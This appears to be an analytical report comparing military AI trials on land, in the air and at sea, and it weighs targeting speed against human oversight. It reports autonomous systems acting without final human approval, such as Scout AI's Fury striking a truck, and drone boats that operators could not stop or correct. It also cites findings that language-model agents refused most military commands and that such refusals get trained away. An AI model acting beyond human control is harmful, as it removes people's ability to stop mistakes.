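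ASGARD currently keeps a human in the loop. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, quotes a report in the British newspaper The i Paper that the system could technically run without human oversight. Insiders did not rule out running it that way if ethical and legal considerations changed. So human approval is a rule the Army has chosen rather than a technical requirement. Many such rules hold in war, but a later order could remove this one without the need for a new system.

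The campaigners argue that faster targeting reduces people to rubber-stamping the machine's output, and that finding tanks on an open plain in an exercise is little preparation for a city. The second point is right. The first is plausible, but neither side has published how long officers spent on each recommendation or how many they refused. The group's director, Chris Cole, went further in Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026), saying that faster decisions would "inevitably" mean more civilian casualties. That doesn't always follow, because if a request used to wait two hours in someone's inbox, removing the wait doesn't reduce scrutiny. Computer Weekly asked the Ministry of Defence how it would prevent greater civilian harm and got no response. The ministry had just chosen 26 companies to develop the "decide" part of ASGARD over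 four years.

### A headquarters under London

In May 2026 the Army tried ASGARD at a much higher level of command. The Aviationist's *Disused London Tube Platforms Double As NATO Command Centre* (2026) describes Exercise Arrcade Strike, in which NATO's Allied Rapid Reaction Corps set up its headquarters on closed platforms at Charing Cross station. Its staff commanded about 100,000 troops in an imaginary war against Russia in 2030. According to the British Army's *Deep Underground*, up to 500 staff processed more than ten terabytes of data a day. A journalist who visited reported on Radio Royal that just over 100 people took part and that 500 was the number for a real deployment. The difference affects any claim about how fast a full headquarters can work.

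Soldier (2026), the Army's magazine, reported that an intelligence analyst could use the software to reduce 1,000 images of important targets to "the 20 that matter", and that it could turn days of staff work into hours. Sorting on that scale is useful, since a tired analyst going through 1,000 images will miss things too. To find out whether the software misses more, somebody would have to search the other 980 images and count the real targets it discarded, as well as the mistakes among the 20 it kept.

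Ian Blair, a technical adviser on ASGARD, told the magazine that if an enemy needs five minutes to find and kill you, you have to do it in four. That is hard to dispute for two artillery batteries hunting each other. It applies less well to a corps headquarters planning the movements of tens of thousands of people, where Walker now claims the biggest gain. Digi24's *„Un moment «tanc versus cal» al secolului nostru*, a Romanian report on his speech in June 2026, reports him saying that a planning cycle that used to take 72 hours now takes one.

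A staff could use some of the time it saves to check the plan. If it drafted the plan in one hour and examined it for ten, it would still finish 61 hours sooner than before. At least at this level, a force can plan faster and also check its plans more closely, if its commanders use the time that way.

Walker also said that ASGARD would let a corps hit up to ten times as many targets in a day, with ammunition as the only limit. As in DASH 1, more output at the same error rate means more mistakes, so a corps that used to strike two wrong targets a day would strike 20. The error rate would have to fall by 90% to keep the number of mistakes the same. This is a better argument for Cole's side than the claim that speed itself makes decisions worse.

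West (2026), in *ARX robot first to plug into British Army’s ASGARD network*, reported in November that a ground robot in Kenya had since sent targets to ASGARD, and that the manufacturer claimed a tenfold speed-up from detection to strike. UA.News' *ARX Robotics integrates ground robot into British Army network* adds that one of the two robots there watched a supply route continuously. A robot that stays by the road will report a vehicle sooner than a patrol that passes twice a day, so part of any speed-up may come from having a sensor in the right place.

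### Three minutes in Morocco

American forces used Maven in African Lion 2026, an exercise with 30 partner nations. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) describes a drill in which staff in Agadir handled a target hundreds of miles away in the desert. "Five years ago, this might have taken two or three hours," said Lt. Col. Ramon Leonguerrero. "We did it in three minutes." A person approved the target and ordered an artillery unit to fire.

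That would make the new process 40 to 60 times as fast. But the three minutes are for one decision, which an officer picked out for journalists, and the two or three hours are his recollection of how long such things "might" have taken. Leonguerrero gave only the total time, not how it was divided between the software and the staff. That division matters more for oversight because it limits how long the person who approved the strike could look at the evidence. That person could have had most of the three minutes if the software needed ten seconds, but thirty seconds at most if it needed two and a half minutes.

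Several military and industry sources told CBS that operators ask Maven questions in plain English through Claude, Anthropic's language model. This lets officers search data that once required a specialist, but it also adds a step where information can be lost. Even a well-written summary may omit the only report that a family is in a target building, and an officer with thirty seconds is unlikely to open the original files.

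Leonguerrero also said that systems that can decide when to fire without a human in the loop already exist, though he would not say whether any operation had used them. Another officer at the exercise told CBS that he would never be comfortable delegating his decisions to a computer.

On the same range, a self-driving vehicle called ULTRA drove ahead of the soldiers, carrying a machine gun that a person fired by remote control. Lt. Vincent Gasparri, who leads an innovation team in the 173rd Airborne Brigade, estimated that two robots replaced about 40 people in one practice breach. In a breach, troops open a way through enemy defences, often with heavy casualties. The robots offered safety as well as speed, and safety can help people judge whether to shoot. A soldier who sees a figure with something in his hands may have to shoot at once or risk dying, whereas a remote operator can wait and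 risk only a robot. That benefit would disappear if the vehicle fired by itself, which a representative of its manufacturer said was technically possible.

### A chain of agents and an empty truck

In February 2026 Scout AI, a Californian start-up, demonstrated a strike in which no person approved the final attack. The company announced that its system, Fury, had run a ground vehicle and several drones from a commander's plain-language order, on real terrain and without manual control (Scout AI, 2026). Jacobs retold the event in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, based on an account in the magazine Wired.

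A person typed in the order. A language model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) made a plan and divided it among smaller models on the vehicle and the drones. These smaller models acted as agents, each working out its own sub-tasks and sending commands to the software that steered its machine. The vehicle drove to a chosen point and released the drones, which searched for the target, an unarmed truck. After the software gave clearance, one drone flew into the truck and set off its explosive charge.

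Scout AI's chief executive, Colby Adcock, told NextGen Defense that the system "keeps the human at the center". A human ordered the attack, but the software then found and destroyed the truck with no further human action, so Fury worked as an autonomous weapon system in this test. Jacobs's account doesn't mention anyone who was watching and could have stopped the attack.

Unlike an ordinary guided drone, Fury has to interpret its orders. If a commander orders an attack on the truck east of the airfield and there are two trucks there, an agent has to work out which one the commander meant, while a simple drone flies to the coordinates its operator entered. Researchers quoted by Defense One (2026) warn that agents can misread instructions in this way and that present safeguards cannot detect such errors. Defense One also cites a paper in which agents derived from the best-known language models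 refused about 98% of commands from military commanders. A company that wants a usable weapon has to train its model not to refuse such commands, which may also remove some refusals that a lawful commander would have wanted to keep.

Collin Otis, Scout AI's chief technology officer, said the software is designed to work within rules of engagement, and the company says its safeguards follow the Geneva Conventions. The demonstration barely tested either claim, because the target was an empty truck on a closed site, where nobody could surrender and no civilian could walk past. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Wired that the United States needs such work to stay competitive, but that it is difficult to verify that these models behave reliably. One filmed success is weak evidence of reliability. Even a system that failed a quarter of the time would succeed ten times in a row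 about once in every 18 attempts, and a company can choose which run to publish. Scout AI expected Fury to need at least another year of development before it was ready for use.

### Civilians, decoys and jamming

Walker, Leonguerrero and the companies mostly reported how long a task took or how many targets a staff could handle. They gave no figures for the conditions that would make those tasks hardest in a war.

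Exercise planners keep civilians off firing ranges. At Hedgehog the software estimated collateral damage, but there was no real neighbourhood around the target, so nobody could compare the estimate with actual harm. Organisers could partly assess the risk to civilians by placing mock ambulances, buses and farm trucks among the targets and counting how many the software flagged and how many of those the officers approved.

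Decoys would be just as easy to add. The British Army lists decoys and camouflage among the protections a modern force needs, and an inflatable launcher costs far less than the missile that destroys it. If ammunition is the only limit on what ASGARD can strike, software that mistakes decoys for real targets would make a corps run out sooner. Walker did not say how many decoys his troops faced in Estonia, or how many they attacked.

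Jamming could disrupt human approval of strikes as well as slow them down. Soldier writes that ASGARD works even in "highly contested digital environments", but gives no test results. In Morocco, the staff in Agadir were hundreds of miles from the artillery. If an enemy had cut the link between them, the gunners would have had to wait, find a closer officer to approve the strike, or fire without approval. A weapon like Fury could carry on without the link, but no one at headquarters could then call it back.

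These gains have not been independently scored either. The officers and companies that reported them all had an interest in the systems, and outsiders have had little success in getting more information. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code*, which lists British military AI programmes, says that the Ministry of Defence refused to give details. Combat records may not make up for this. According to Airwars (2026), when reporters asked about a 2024 strike in Iraq that killed a student, a spokesperson replied that the US military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific strikes.

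## What have experiments at sea shown?

Navies have held many of their AI trials in waters that merchant ships and fishing boats were using, whereas armies keep civilians off their firing ranges. The traffic makes the trials a more realistic test of whether software can pick out one suspicious ship among hundreds of ordinary ones, but also makes them riskier, because a faulty drone boat can hit somebody who never agreed to take part.

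Navies want uncrewed boats that can stay at sea for weeks and film passing ships. Software then looks for unusual behaviour, such as a tanker that slows down above an undersea cable. Boats and drone aircraft also pass sensor data to one another, so one can find a target and another can fire at it.

### Task Force 59 in the Gulf

Vice Adm. Brad Cooper set up Task Force 59, the US Navy's first unit for uncrewed systems and AI, in September 2021. It worked from Bahrain and Aqaba in Jordan, according to U.S. Naval Forces Central Command's *U.S. Launches New Unmanned & AI Systems Integration Event*. The command's *U.S., UAE Naval Forces Complete First-Ever Bilateral Unmanned Exercise* (2023) describes the basic method. Five uncrewed boats filmed nearby vessels and sent the images to centres ashore, where AI helped to detect, identify and classify them. The task force also had tools for detecting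 anomalous behaviour, according to DefenseScoop's *Robo-ship from US Navy task force launches missiles in Middle East region*. False alarms do little harm in this kind of work, because an officer can send a boat to check.

U.S. Naval Forces Central Command's *Task Force 59 Completes Digital Horizon Event* reports that the task force ran its boats for more than 25,000 hours in about a year. That equals about three boats at sea around the clock, in a region that includes the Gulf, the Red Sea and part of the Indian Ocean. The hours measure the boats' endurance, but not how many smugglers the software missed or how many innocent ships it flagged.

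In 2023 the fleet used 12 uncrewed platforms on routine patrols around the Strait of Hormuz, although Breaking Defense (2023) noted that the Navy did not say which ones. That October the task force armed its boats, and one hit a target boat with a small missile. U.S. Naval Forces Central Command's *Exercise Digital Talon Advances Unmanned Lethality at Sea* (2023) called this the first use of lethal munitions from uncrewed boats in the Middle East. An operator ashore decided to engage, which kept a human in the loop, but the operator depended on a radio link to see the target. At Digital Horizon, a trial in late 2022, the task force had already tested a backup network in which uncrewed craft relay images for one another when normal communications fail. By November 2024 it was testing links between craft beyond each other's horizon, according to *Task Group 59.1 Conducts Digital Talon 3.0*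 (2024).

### Six boats at Unitas

Colombia hosted Unitas, a yearly naval exercise, in July 2023. About 7,000 people and 26 warships and other vessels took part, by the U.S. Navy's count. The exercise's best-known result comes from Rear Adm. James Aiken, who commanded the U.S. 4th Fleet. He said that an uncrewed boat and an uncrewed aircraft passed information to each other, and that the force used a partner country's missiles against six fast patrol boats coming towards it. "We were six for six," he said in Nextgov's *The Pentagon is already testing tomorrow's AI-powered swarm drones, ships*.

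The result shows that two drones and a foreign missile could work as one kill chain, which is hard because allied navies often use equipment that was never designed to connect. It is weaker evidence about telling attackers from civilian boats. Aiken did not mention any ferries or fishing boats among the attackers, and in a real strait the crew may have to hit six boats and leave a seventh alone. He also did not say who approved the shots or how long that person had to decide.

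In October 2023 the 4th Fleet tried the idea again with an inert rocket. DVIDS's *Hybrid Fleet Campaign Event 2023* (2023) shows that a drone aircraft gave an uncrewed boat targeting information and visual confirmation of the target, while observers on a Navy transport ship watched the same video. Live video gives a supervisor something to check, whereas the operator in the Air Force's Mojave missile test had only a simulated track.

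### Three failures in 2025

In 2023 the Pentagon started Replicator, a $1 billion programme to acquire thousands of air and sea drones within two years. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the American aim was harder to achieve than what Ukraine had done in the Black Sea. People mostly steer Ukraine's boats by remote control, and the boats cost close to $250,000 each. The US Navy wanted boats that could move in swarms without human command, at up to a few million dollars each.

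The first of three failures came in May 2025, as the Navy was launching 30 drone boats. Boats running Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software, rejected their inputs and idled. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post hostile to Anduril, says that the idle boats became a potential hazard to other vessels and that crews were towing them in until 9 a.m. the next day. The Navy said that it had handled the exercise safely. The operators could see that something was wrong but could not correct it remotely.

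On 23 June a drone boat capsized the vessel towing it out of a Californian harbour and threw the captain into the water. The Navy told DefenseScoop that the drone had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on" (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). The Navy did not answer when asked whether a person or a malfunction had sent the command.

According to a passage from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the drone's safety lock, and its autonomy mode came on. In that mode the drone had to keep 80 metres away from every other object, which it could not do while tied to a towboat. It sped off, pulled from side to side and overturned the towboat. It then turned back towards the captain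 in the water, and it remains unclear why.

The captain had the best view of the danger but could not take control of the drone. The operator on the dock could send it commands, and one of those commands had caused the accident. Another captain protected the man in the water by driving his own boat between the man and the drone, and a third boat then pulled the man out. The incident lasted three minutes, which would have left little time to telephone someone ashore, explain the problem and wait for a remote shutdown.

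After the accident, the Navy stopped the activity for a safety review and added procedures. According to Manson, engineers fitted a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display which mode they were in. Both changes are sensible, and with the display, people nearby no longer have to guess what the boat is about to do. But neither change would by itself let a towboat captain stop a drone already moving.

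The third failure, the collision at the center of Reuters' report, happened during a test off California in July. A drone boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix the software fault, a second boat struck its side, jumped over the deck and crashed back into the water. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. The Maritime Executive (2025) reports that video shows the moving boat riding over the other's foredeck and apparently continuing on its course.

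Avoiding a motionless object is one of the simplest things a boat must do. The supervisors were focused on the stopped boat when the second boat, which was still working, ran into it. It is unclear whether anyone saw the collision coming or could have stopped the second boat. At 30 knots a boat covers about 450 metres in half a minute, so even a person with a working stop button would have needed to be watching the second boat at the right moment.

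A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error together caused both the June and July accidents, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software added to them. The Navy declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, whose software had been on the boat that capsized the towboat. L3Harris said it stood behind its product and that the operator who sent the June message was not its employee.

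A Pentagon spokesperson called the tests part of a "competitive and iterative approach". This defence is partly fair, since prototypes ought to fail in trials rather than in war. But the public learned of the collision only because someone gave Reuters the videos, whereas in April the Navy office that buys these boats had publicly called a software demonstration "a major step forward". Outsiders cannot work out a failure rate when the Navy announces its successes but they learn of accidents from journalists. Replicator was less than two months from its deadline when the towboat capsized. It delivered hundreds of drones instead of thousands, and Manson writes that its creators were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel.

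### Bigger and better-armed boats in 2026

A year later, in July 2026, sailors at the Pacific exercise RIMPAC drove a drone boat with an explosive warhead into the *Peleliu*, a retired assault ship, and blew a large hole in its hull at the waterline. A second boat filmed the strike from close by. Both boats were of BlackSea's type, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026). The warhead worked, but the ship was an easy target, like the empty truck in Scout AI's test.

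At the same exercise, a wind-powered Saildrone vessel launched two missiles while working with an aircraft carrier's group. It also combined its sensors with a helicopter's to detect, classify and identify a mock threat, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Navy launches missiles from its first drone sailboat* (2026). This second test may be more useful for oversight, because a helicopter crew can look at a ship that a distant sensor has only classified.

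The Navy is also buying larger vessels. The manufacturer Leidos says its *Sea Hunter* covered more than 2,000 nautical miles autonomously at RIMPAC, and that another of its vessels became the first of its size to deploy with a carrier group (Defense Daily, *Leidos MUSVs Successfully Operated With Navy At RIMPAC, Carrier Strike Group*, 2026). In June, Barrett (2026) reported in *US Navy selects companies for at-sea MUSV prototype testing* that the Navy had chosen seven companies to compete for a contract for such medium-sized vessels. By late September the Navy had ordered 30, though it had "persistently struggled" in this field (Trevithick, *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships*, 2026).

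### Allied trials in Portugal and the Baltic

Portugal hosts REPMUS, the largest regular trial of uncrewed naval systems. The September 2025 trial involved 24 nations and about 300 uncrewed platforms, according to the European Defence Agency's *EDA, NATO enable real-world testing of unmanned systems* (2025). Ukrainians commanded the team that played the enemy. That team had 57 uncrewed boats, according to a slide deck cited in Defense-Aerospace's *Ukraine’s Navy Leads Opposing Force at REPMUS 2025 in Portugal*.

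Odessa Journal's *Ukraine wins all 5 scenarios at NATO REPMUS 2025 Naval exercises*, a Ukrainian retelling of a report in the German newspaper FAZ, says that Ukraine won all five scenarios against NATO forces and "sank" at least one frigate, whose side had failed to notice fast drone boats approaching. A Portuguese officer, Capt. Valter de Bulha Almeida, told Defense News (2025) that he cared much more about developing tactics than about who was winning. Exercise rules can favour one side, so the five defeats don't predict the result of a real battle. But they do support automated detection, because a crew can't respond to an attack it hasn't noticed, however quickly it makes decisions.

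The next year's exercise ran from 31 August to 25 September 2026, again with 300 systems, and included representatives of 36 navies (The Brussels Times, *NATO maritime exercise tests 300 drones in push for uncrewed supremacy*, 2026). In one event, teams used more than 60 uncrewed platforms to attack and defend the Portuguese frigate *Bartolomeu Dias* (Cazalet, *REPMUS 26*, 2026). When friendly and hostile drones are around the same ship, its crew has to spot them and tell them apart.

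A series of incidents between 2022 and 2024 drew attention to how exposed the Baltic's seabed cables and pipelines are, according to Naval News' *NATO’s Task Force X Baltic Demonstrates Multi-Domain Response*. For three weeks in June 2025, NATO used more than 70 air, surface and undersea systems to watch real ships there. The systems tracked hundreds of vessels a day, including ships of the Russian "shadow fleet", according to NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026). In *Unmanned Saildrones Track Russian ‘Shadow Fleet’ During NATO Baltic Sea Operations* (Schuler, 2025), the manufacturer says four of its Saildrones helped to identify shadow fleet ships.

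NATO Allied Command Transformation puts the uncrewed boats' average availability at 75% for eight hours a day. That is about six hours in every 24, which leaves long gaps in which a captain could drag an anchor at night, unless the boats' shifts overlapped. It also says that the boats cost one-third as much as frigates giving comparable coverage, which is a real saving for surveillance. But a navy that replaced its frigates with drones would see more while losing some of its ability to board suspicious ships or rescue their crews.

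### Supervising from over the horizon

Most ships that a sensor finds at sea are neutral and harmless. Suppose that software watches 500 ships in a day and five of them pose a threat. If it catches all five and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the watch officer gets about 30 alerts, 25 of them false. The officer can manage that if the next step is a closer look. Firing a missile at each flagged ship would be disastrous, and hitting a neutral ship could bring another country into the conflict.

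Officers often have time for a closer look at a contact. A tanker at 12 knots takes about 27 minutes to cover 10 kilometres, while a drone boat at 40 knots takes about eight. Missiles leave far less time, which is why warships already carry defences that can fire automatically. A navy can therefore insist on slow, careful checks for some kinds of contact but lack the time for them with others.

Distance causes a different problem. *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (2026), an Anduril press release published in Seapower, reports that in a July 2026 trial, seabed sensors detected an undersea drone, and seconds later an operator in a Navy control centre saw it on a screen and could act. Remote supervision should work this way, but it requires every link between the sensors and the operator to work, and a boat on its own may be hours from the nearest sailor.

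An autonomous boat must obey the international collision rules. When two powered vessels cross, for example, the one that sees the other on its right must give way. L3Harris (2022) reported that a large Navy transport had completed more than 120 hours of autonomous navigation under these rules, manoeuvring safely through a series of set scenarios. That is about five days, but a vessel on patrol for weeks will meet captains who break the rules, fishing boats that turn without warning and ships that radio to ask what it intends to do.

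Engineers also have to choose what a boat does when nobody can contact it. If it stops, it can become a hazard, as stopped boats did in both May and July 2025. If it turns for home, it has to cross traffic without supervision. If it is armed and carries on with its mission, it might attack a ferry.

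## How do the experiments and studies set ethics beside speed?

Officials who present these trials usually say that the force has become faster and that people stay in charge. In the air and on land, they often give a figure for the gain in speed. To show that people stay in charge, they mostly describe an arrangement, such as an operator who must approve each shot. Data on how often operators refuse, how many errors they catch and how long they spend reviewing would be better evidence that they can stop a mistake.

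### What sponsors claim and what they publish

In this table, "none" means that the published accounts give no result. Unpublished results may exist.

| Trial | Stated aim | Speed results | Quality results | Oversight results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH sprints (air) | Faster battle management by people and software together | Decisions 7 times faster in DASH 1, various figures later | "On par" with people in DASH 1 and 2; 97% valid plans from the best tool in DASH 3 | None |
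| Experiment 3 and Capstone 2025 (air) | Test AI recommendations on targets | None | One tool became more accurate, no figures | Operators found and corrected faults, no count |
| YFQ-44A missile shot (air) | Fire a missile on an operator's command | None | One successful launch at a simulated target | An operator authorised it, no review time |
| Scarlet Dragon (land) | More efficient targeting | No times, but about 20 people matched a cell of more than 2,000 | None | Operators switched off failing algorithms, no count |
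| ASGARD in Estonia (land) | Faster strikes at longer range | "Hours" became "minutes" | None | None |
| African Lion drill (land) | Practise a distant strike | 3 minutes instead of 2 or 3 hours | None | A person approved the strike, no review time |
| Task Force 59 (sea) | Watch more of the sea | None | None | An operator decided to fire, no review time |
| Unitas 2023 (sea) | Connect drones with a partner's missiles | None | Six hits on six boats | None |
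| Drone boat tests, 2025 (sea) | Boats that move in swarms without human command | None | Three failures, no failure rate | Operators could not correct idling boats remotely |

None of these trials has published figures for how often operators refused a recommendation, how many errors they caught or missed, or how long they took to review a recommendation. The best evidence of oversight comes from Capstone and Scarlet Dragon, where operators noticed that a tool was performing badly and changed it or switched it off. Sponsors of the sea trials also published little about speed, so the imbalance between reporting on speed and reporting on oversight is mainly in the air and land trials.

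Some of the missing data probably exists, at least for Maven and the July 2026 DASH sprint. There is a good reason to keep error rates secret, since an enemy could learn from them which decoys work. But officers willingly told journalists that an enemy has three minutes to move a launcher, which would also be useful for an enemy to know. A simpler explanation is that speed is easier to measure, because nobody can count missed errors without knowing the right answers beforehand.

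In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) uses the Vietnam War to warn officers who plan with AI that convenient numbers can mislead them. Captured territory meant little in that war, so the Pentagon counted enemy dead. Units exaggerated the count to please their superiors, and even an accurate count could not have measured the Viet Cong's determination to keep fighting. A later study found that only 2% of American commanders thought the body count was an effective measure of success.

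A time is harder to inflate than a body count, but officials can choose what to time, as the DASH 2 figures of 16, 120 and 400 times showed. A time also doesn't measure whether the target was the right one. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, objects to treating what is easy to count as all that matters, though he doesn't want planners to give up numbers and agrees that a force must act effectively before its enemy does. Annett likewise asks for measures of decision quality, including how well commanders can control escalation, but she doesn't say how to score it. One possible measure is how often a staff manages to cancel a strike when new information arrives after approval.

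### Oversight as a limit on speed

If human checks take time, a force that wants more speed may have to accept fewer of them. Layton (2021) takes this view in *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, writing that a system that needs too much human intervention may be of doubtful use. This view assumes that checking takes up a large part of the total time and that the time saved would change the result of a fight.

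To test the first assumption, experimenters could time each step separately. Suppose a strike takes 40 minutes, two of which an officer spends reviewing the target. Removing the review would save only 5% of the time. But if software cut the other 38 minutes to one, the same two-minute review would take up two-thirds of the total, making the officer look like the bottleneck. So even if the view is wrong about a force's present system, it may be right about the next one.

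Layton, an academic and a reserve officer in the Royal Australian Air Force, wrote his paper for the Australian Defence College, though the views are his own. He tested nothing and calls thinking about AI's effect on war "inherently an exercise in speculation". But he works out in unusual detail what people and machines would each do in a battle.

He sums up AI's military use as "find and fool". Software can find things in a cluttered background much faster than people can, and in his view better, so a force locates its enemy and makes decisions sooner. But the software is brittle, and deceiving it takes much less effort than building it. Each side would therefore use AI both to find the enemy and to deceive the enemy's AI with false signals.

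Layton suggests replacing Boyd's loop with "sense–predict–agree–act". The AI senses the surroundings, predicts what the enemy will do and works out a response. Once a person agrees, the AI sends instructions to the machines. This would be quick, but the person comes in only after the software has interpreted the situation and chosen a response. The cycle has no step for her to form her own view, which she would need in order to disagree for a good reason.

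**At sea**, cheap floats, gliders and satellites would track ships so well that every captain would have to assume the enemy knew the ship's position. Layton cites an American project for floats that cost about $500 each and last a year. Several uncrewed boats could leave port with a warship and transmit copies of its electronic or acoustic signature to confuse the enemy's tracking. For an attack, he proposes a large missile ship at the rear, an uncrewed vessel far forward to find targets, and a small crewed warship between them. The middle ship is a sensible answer to jamming because its crew would be close enough to redirect the uncrewed vessel when a link to a distant headquarters would fail. Against incoming missiles, Layton expects crews to be on the loop, and out of the loop when too many missiles arrive at once.

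**On land**, defenders would place sensors along the routes an enemy is likely to use. AI would combine their data and give a commander a ranked list of targets with a weapon for each. Once she approved the list, the AI would assign the weapons and make sure they did not endanger friendly troops. Layton includes no such check for civilians, so the commander would have to consider them herself when approving the list. He writes that defended territory, where people may be living, could quickly become a "no-go zone".

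Layton makes a strong case for speed on land. In July 2014 a Ukrainian brigade near the Russian border noticed small drones overhead, and soon afterwards about 40 salvos of rockets hit it. Within five minutes they had killed some 30 soldiers, injured several hundred and destroyed the equipment of two battalions. He reports that Russian forces in Ukraine took 12 to 15 minutes from finding a target to destroying it, and three or four minutes in later exercises. A unit under that threat can't spend half an hour deciding whether to move or shoot back.

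He also cites a US Army live-fire demonstration in Germany, in which one program found targets in satellite data and another matched weapons to them. This cut a process that had taken minutes or hours to a few seconds. Layton gives neither an error rate nor a figure for time spent on human review, and both are also missing for the later trials. Layton also reports that in 2020 it took two people to operate one of the US Army's experimental robotic combat vehicles. The Army hoped that by 2035 one person would control 12, which would leave each vehicle with one twenty-fourth of the human attention it had before.

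**In the air**, people would set the strategy, choose targets and approve the use of weapons, while AI flew the aircraft and handled dogfight manoeuvres. Layton points out that an uncrewed fighter may not need weapons. It could force an attacking pilot to turn and burn fuel, or follow the attacker and broadcast its position. Over enemy territory, unarmed drones could provoke air defences into revealing themselves. He thinks it imprudent to rely on a long-range link to supervise an armed drone in a major war, because the enemy would jam it. He would rather keep using the drones to find and fool the enemy, and have a nearby aircrew approve any shots.

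This division of work is the paper's best idea for reconciling oversight with speed. A drone that only searches or distracts can act at once, while people save their attention for decisions to use force. A military can therefore speed up much of a battle and still require human approval for strikes. Some risk remains, because an unarmed drone can still collide with an airliner or report one as a bomber.

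Layton wants people involved mainly because AI fails in ways that nobody can reliably predict. He warns that when failures are rare, operators may gradually stop controlling a system and only watch it. He calls ethics integral to every layer of AI technology and says that people in air defence would be accountable for approving weapons, but he develops neither point far. If the software became reliable, his main argument would weaken, but the argument from accountability would still apply.

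He quotes the former chess champion Garry Kasparov as evidence for teams of people and machines. Kasparov described a tournament in which such teams beat the strongest computers. Gallitelli's article gives a good reason for caution about that example by citing Tolstoy's point that a chess player can see the whole board and knows the rules won't change, while a commander has neither advantage.

### Oversight as a source of trust

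Nurkin and Siegel argue that testing, training and ethical rules help the Pentagon to adopt AI sooner, because soldiers must trust it before they will use it well. Their study, funded by the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, draws on workshops and interviews with defence specialists between November 2022 and June 2023. The company's interest in selling such systems may help to explain why Nurkin and Siegel ask how to speed up adoption rather than whether to, though it doesn't make their argument wrong.

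Their argument assumes that trust depends on how well a tool works. To test this, experimenters could give crews two tools that look the same, one of which makes many more mistakes. If the crews came to rely on both equally, trust would be a poor sign of safety. If crews used a tool just as readily without safeguards, the safeguards would not be the reason they adopt it.

Besides realistic trials, Nurkin and Siegel want a publicity campaign about the value and safety of military AI. A successful campaign could increase trust without improving any tool. And if the purpose of oversight is to get soldiers to use the software, a sponsor has little reason to continue the oversight once soldiers are using it.

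The study does recognise that people can misuse their control in two ways. Organisers of a Marine Corps trial of language models warned that untrained users might act on answers the software had invented. Nurkin and Siegel add that people may interfere when the machine is right. An officer who refused everything would therefore score well in an experiment that counted only refusals, so the experiment would also have to count the good recommendations she rejected.

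The experiments and studies raise but do not settle some of the hardest questions, including when a machine's judgement might override a commander's and how to compare the risk of AI in a kill chain with the risk of human error. It is fair to ask critics to make that comparison. Part of the answer would have to come from experiments that publish error rates for both people and software, which DASH 2 did not do.

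### Oversight as a handicap

A common argument for military AI is that a force that requires human approval before machines fire will lose to an enemy that does not. Annett comes close to this argument when she writes that an emphasis on fast decisions tends to push multinational norms into the background, because acting quickly with AI brings more advantage than slowly agreeing on rules. But she also says that faster fighting does not reduce people's responsibility, and she wants commanders to exercise "human authority at machine speed".

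People cannot deliberate at machine speed, so they have to exercise much of that authority in advance. Annett would build ethical and legal limits into the software's objectives, displays and escalation thresholds instead of relying on occasional outside reviews. For example, a commander might allow a ship's guns to fire at any boat that comes within two kilometres at more than 30 knots. The rule can be applied instantly, but it would also allow fire on a coastguard launch speeding to a rescue unless someone had foreseen that case and excluded it. Annett offers no trial results on how often commanders would foresee such cases.

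Nurkin and Siegel fear that the United States will lose its military edge over China if the Pentagon adopts AI slowly, but the delays they describe have little to do with human approval of strikes. In one case the Army wanted an electronic warfare algorithm from the Navy. The laboratory that developed it took nine months to approve the transfer, and after 18 months officials decided that the agreement between the two services was inadequate. A force can buy and share software faster and still give its officers time to examine a target.

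Within a battle, however, the handicap could be serious. Layton says that combat at sea and in the air follows Lanchester's square law. For two sides of equal quality, the square of one side's strength minus the square of the other's stays constant as they fight. If 20 aircraft meet 10, the larger side destroys all ten and ends with about 17, the square root of 300 (400 minus 100). Suppose instead that two equal fleets of ten ships meet, and one strikes first and disables three ships while the other waits for an officer's approval. The first to strike then wins the remaining fight of ten against seven with about seven ships left, though the fleets would have been evenly matched without the delay.

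The result changes if the first salvo hits decoys. The fleet that fired gains nothing, and its ships generally have to return to a distant port for more missiles. Layton therefore suggests that the naval maxim "attack effectively first" may become "attack effectively". In that case, an officer who spots a decoy adds to her fleet's fighting power as well as protecting bystanders. The calculation is only a guide, since Gallitelli cites South African researchers who seriously doubt that Lanchester's theories apply to real battles.

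The handicap argument therefore assumes that the enemy fights without oversight, and that it gains more from the extra speed than it loses through extra mistakes. War games could test the second assumption. Two equal forces would fight repeatedly, one with human approval and one without, while the organisers varied the number of decoys and neutral ships. If the supervised side kept losing even with many decoys, the handicap would be real, at least in the game. If it won once decoys became common, approval would be an advantage. Even a real handicap would not settle the ethical question, because states already accept some military disadvantages, such as not using poison gas.

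### Does faster sorting leave people more time to think?

Defenders of these systems have a good reply to the charge that speed crowds out judgement. Software can do the slow work of searching and sorting, which gives people more time to think. Nurkin and Siegel say that tasks that used to take analysts days now take hours, so they can concentrate on what matters most. Their example is Ukrainian software that translates and analyses intercepted Russian messages. An analyst spared hours of routine radio traffic may well understand the important messages better.

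But a commander can also use the saved time to attack more targets, so the time left for judgement depends on how many targets the commander wants. Suppose a team spends an hour on each target, 50 minutes sorting data and 10 judging the result, and software cuts the sorting to five minutes. The team could still handle one target an hour and spend 55 minutes judging it. It could also handle four an hour and keep 10 minutes of judgement for each. If the commander demanded ten an hour, the team would have one minute to judge each target.

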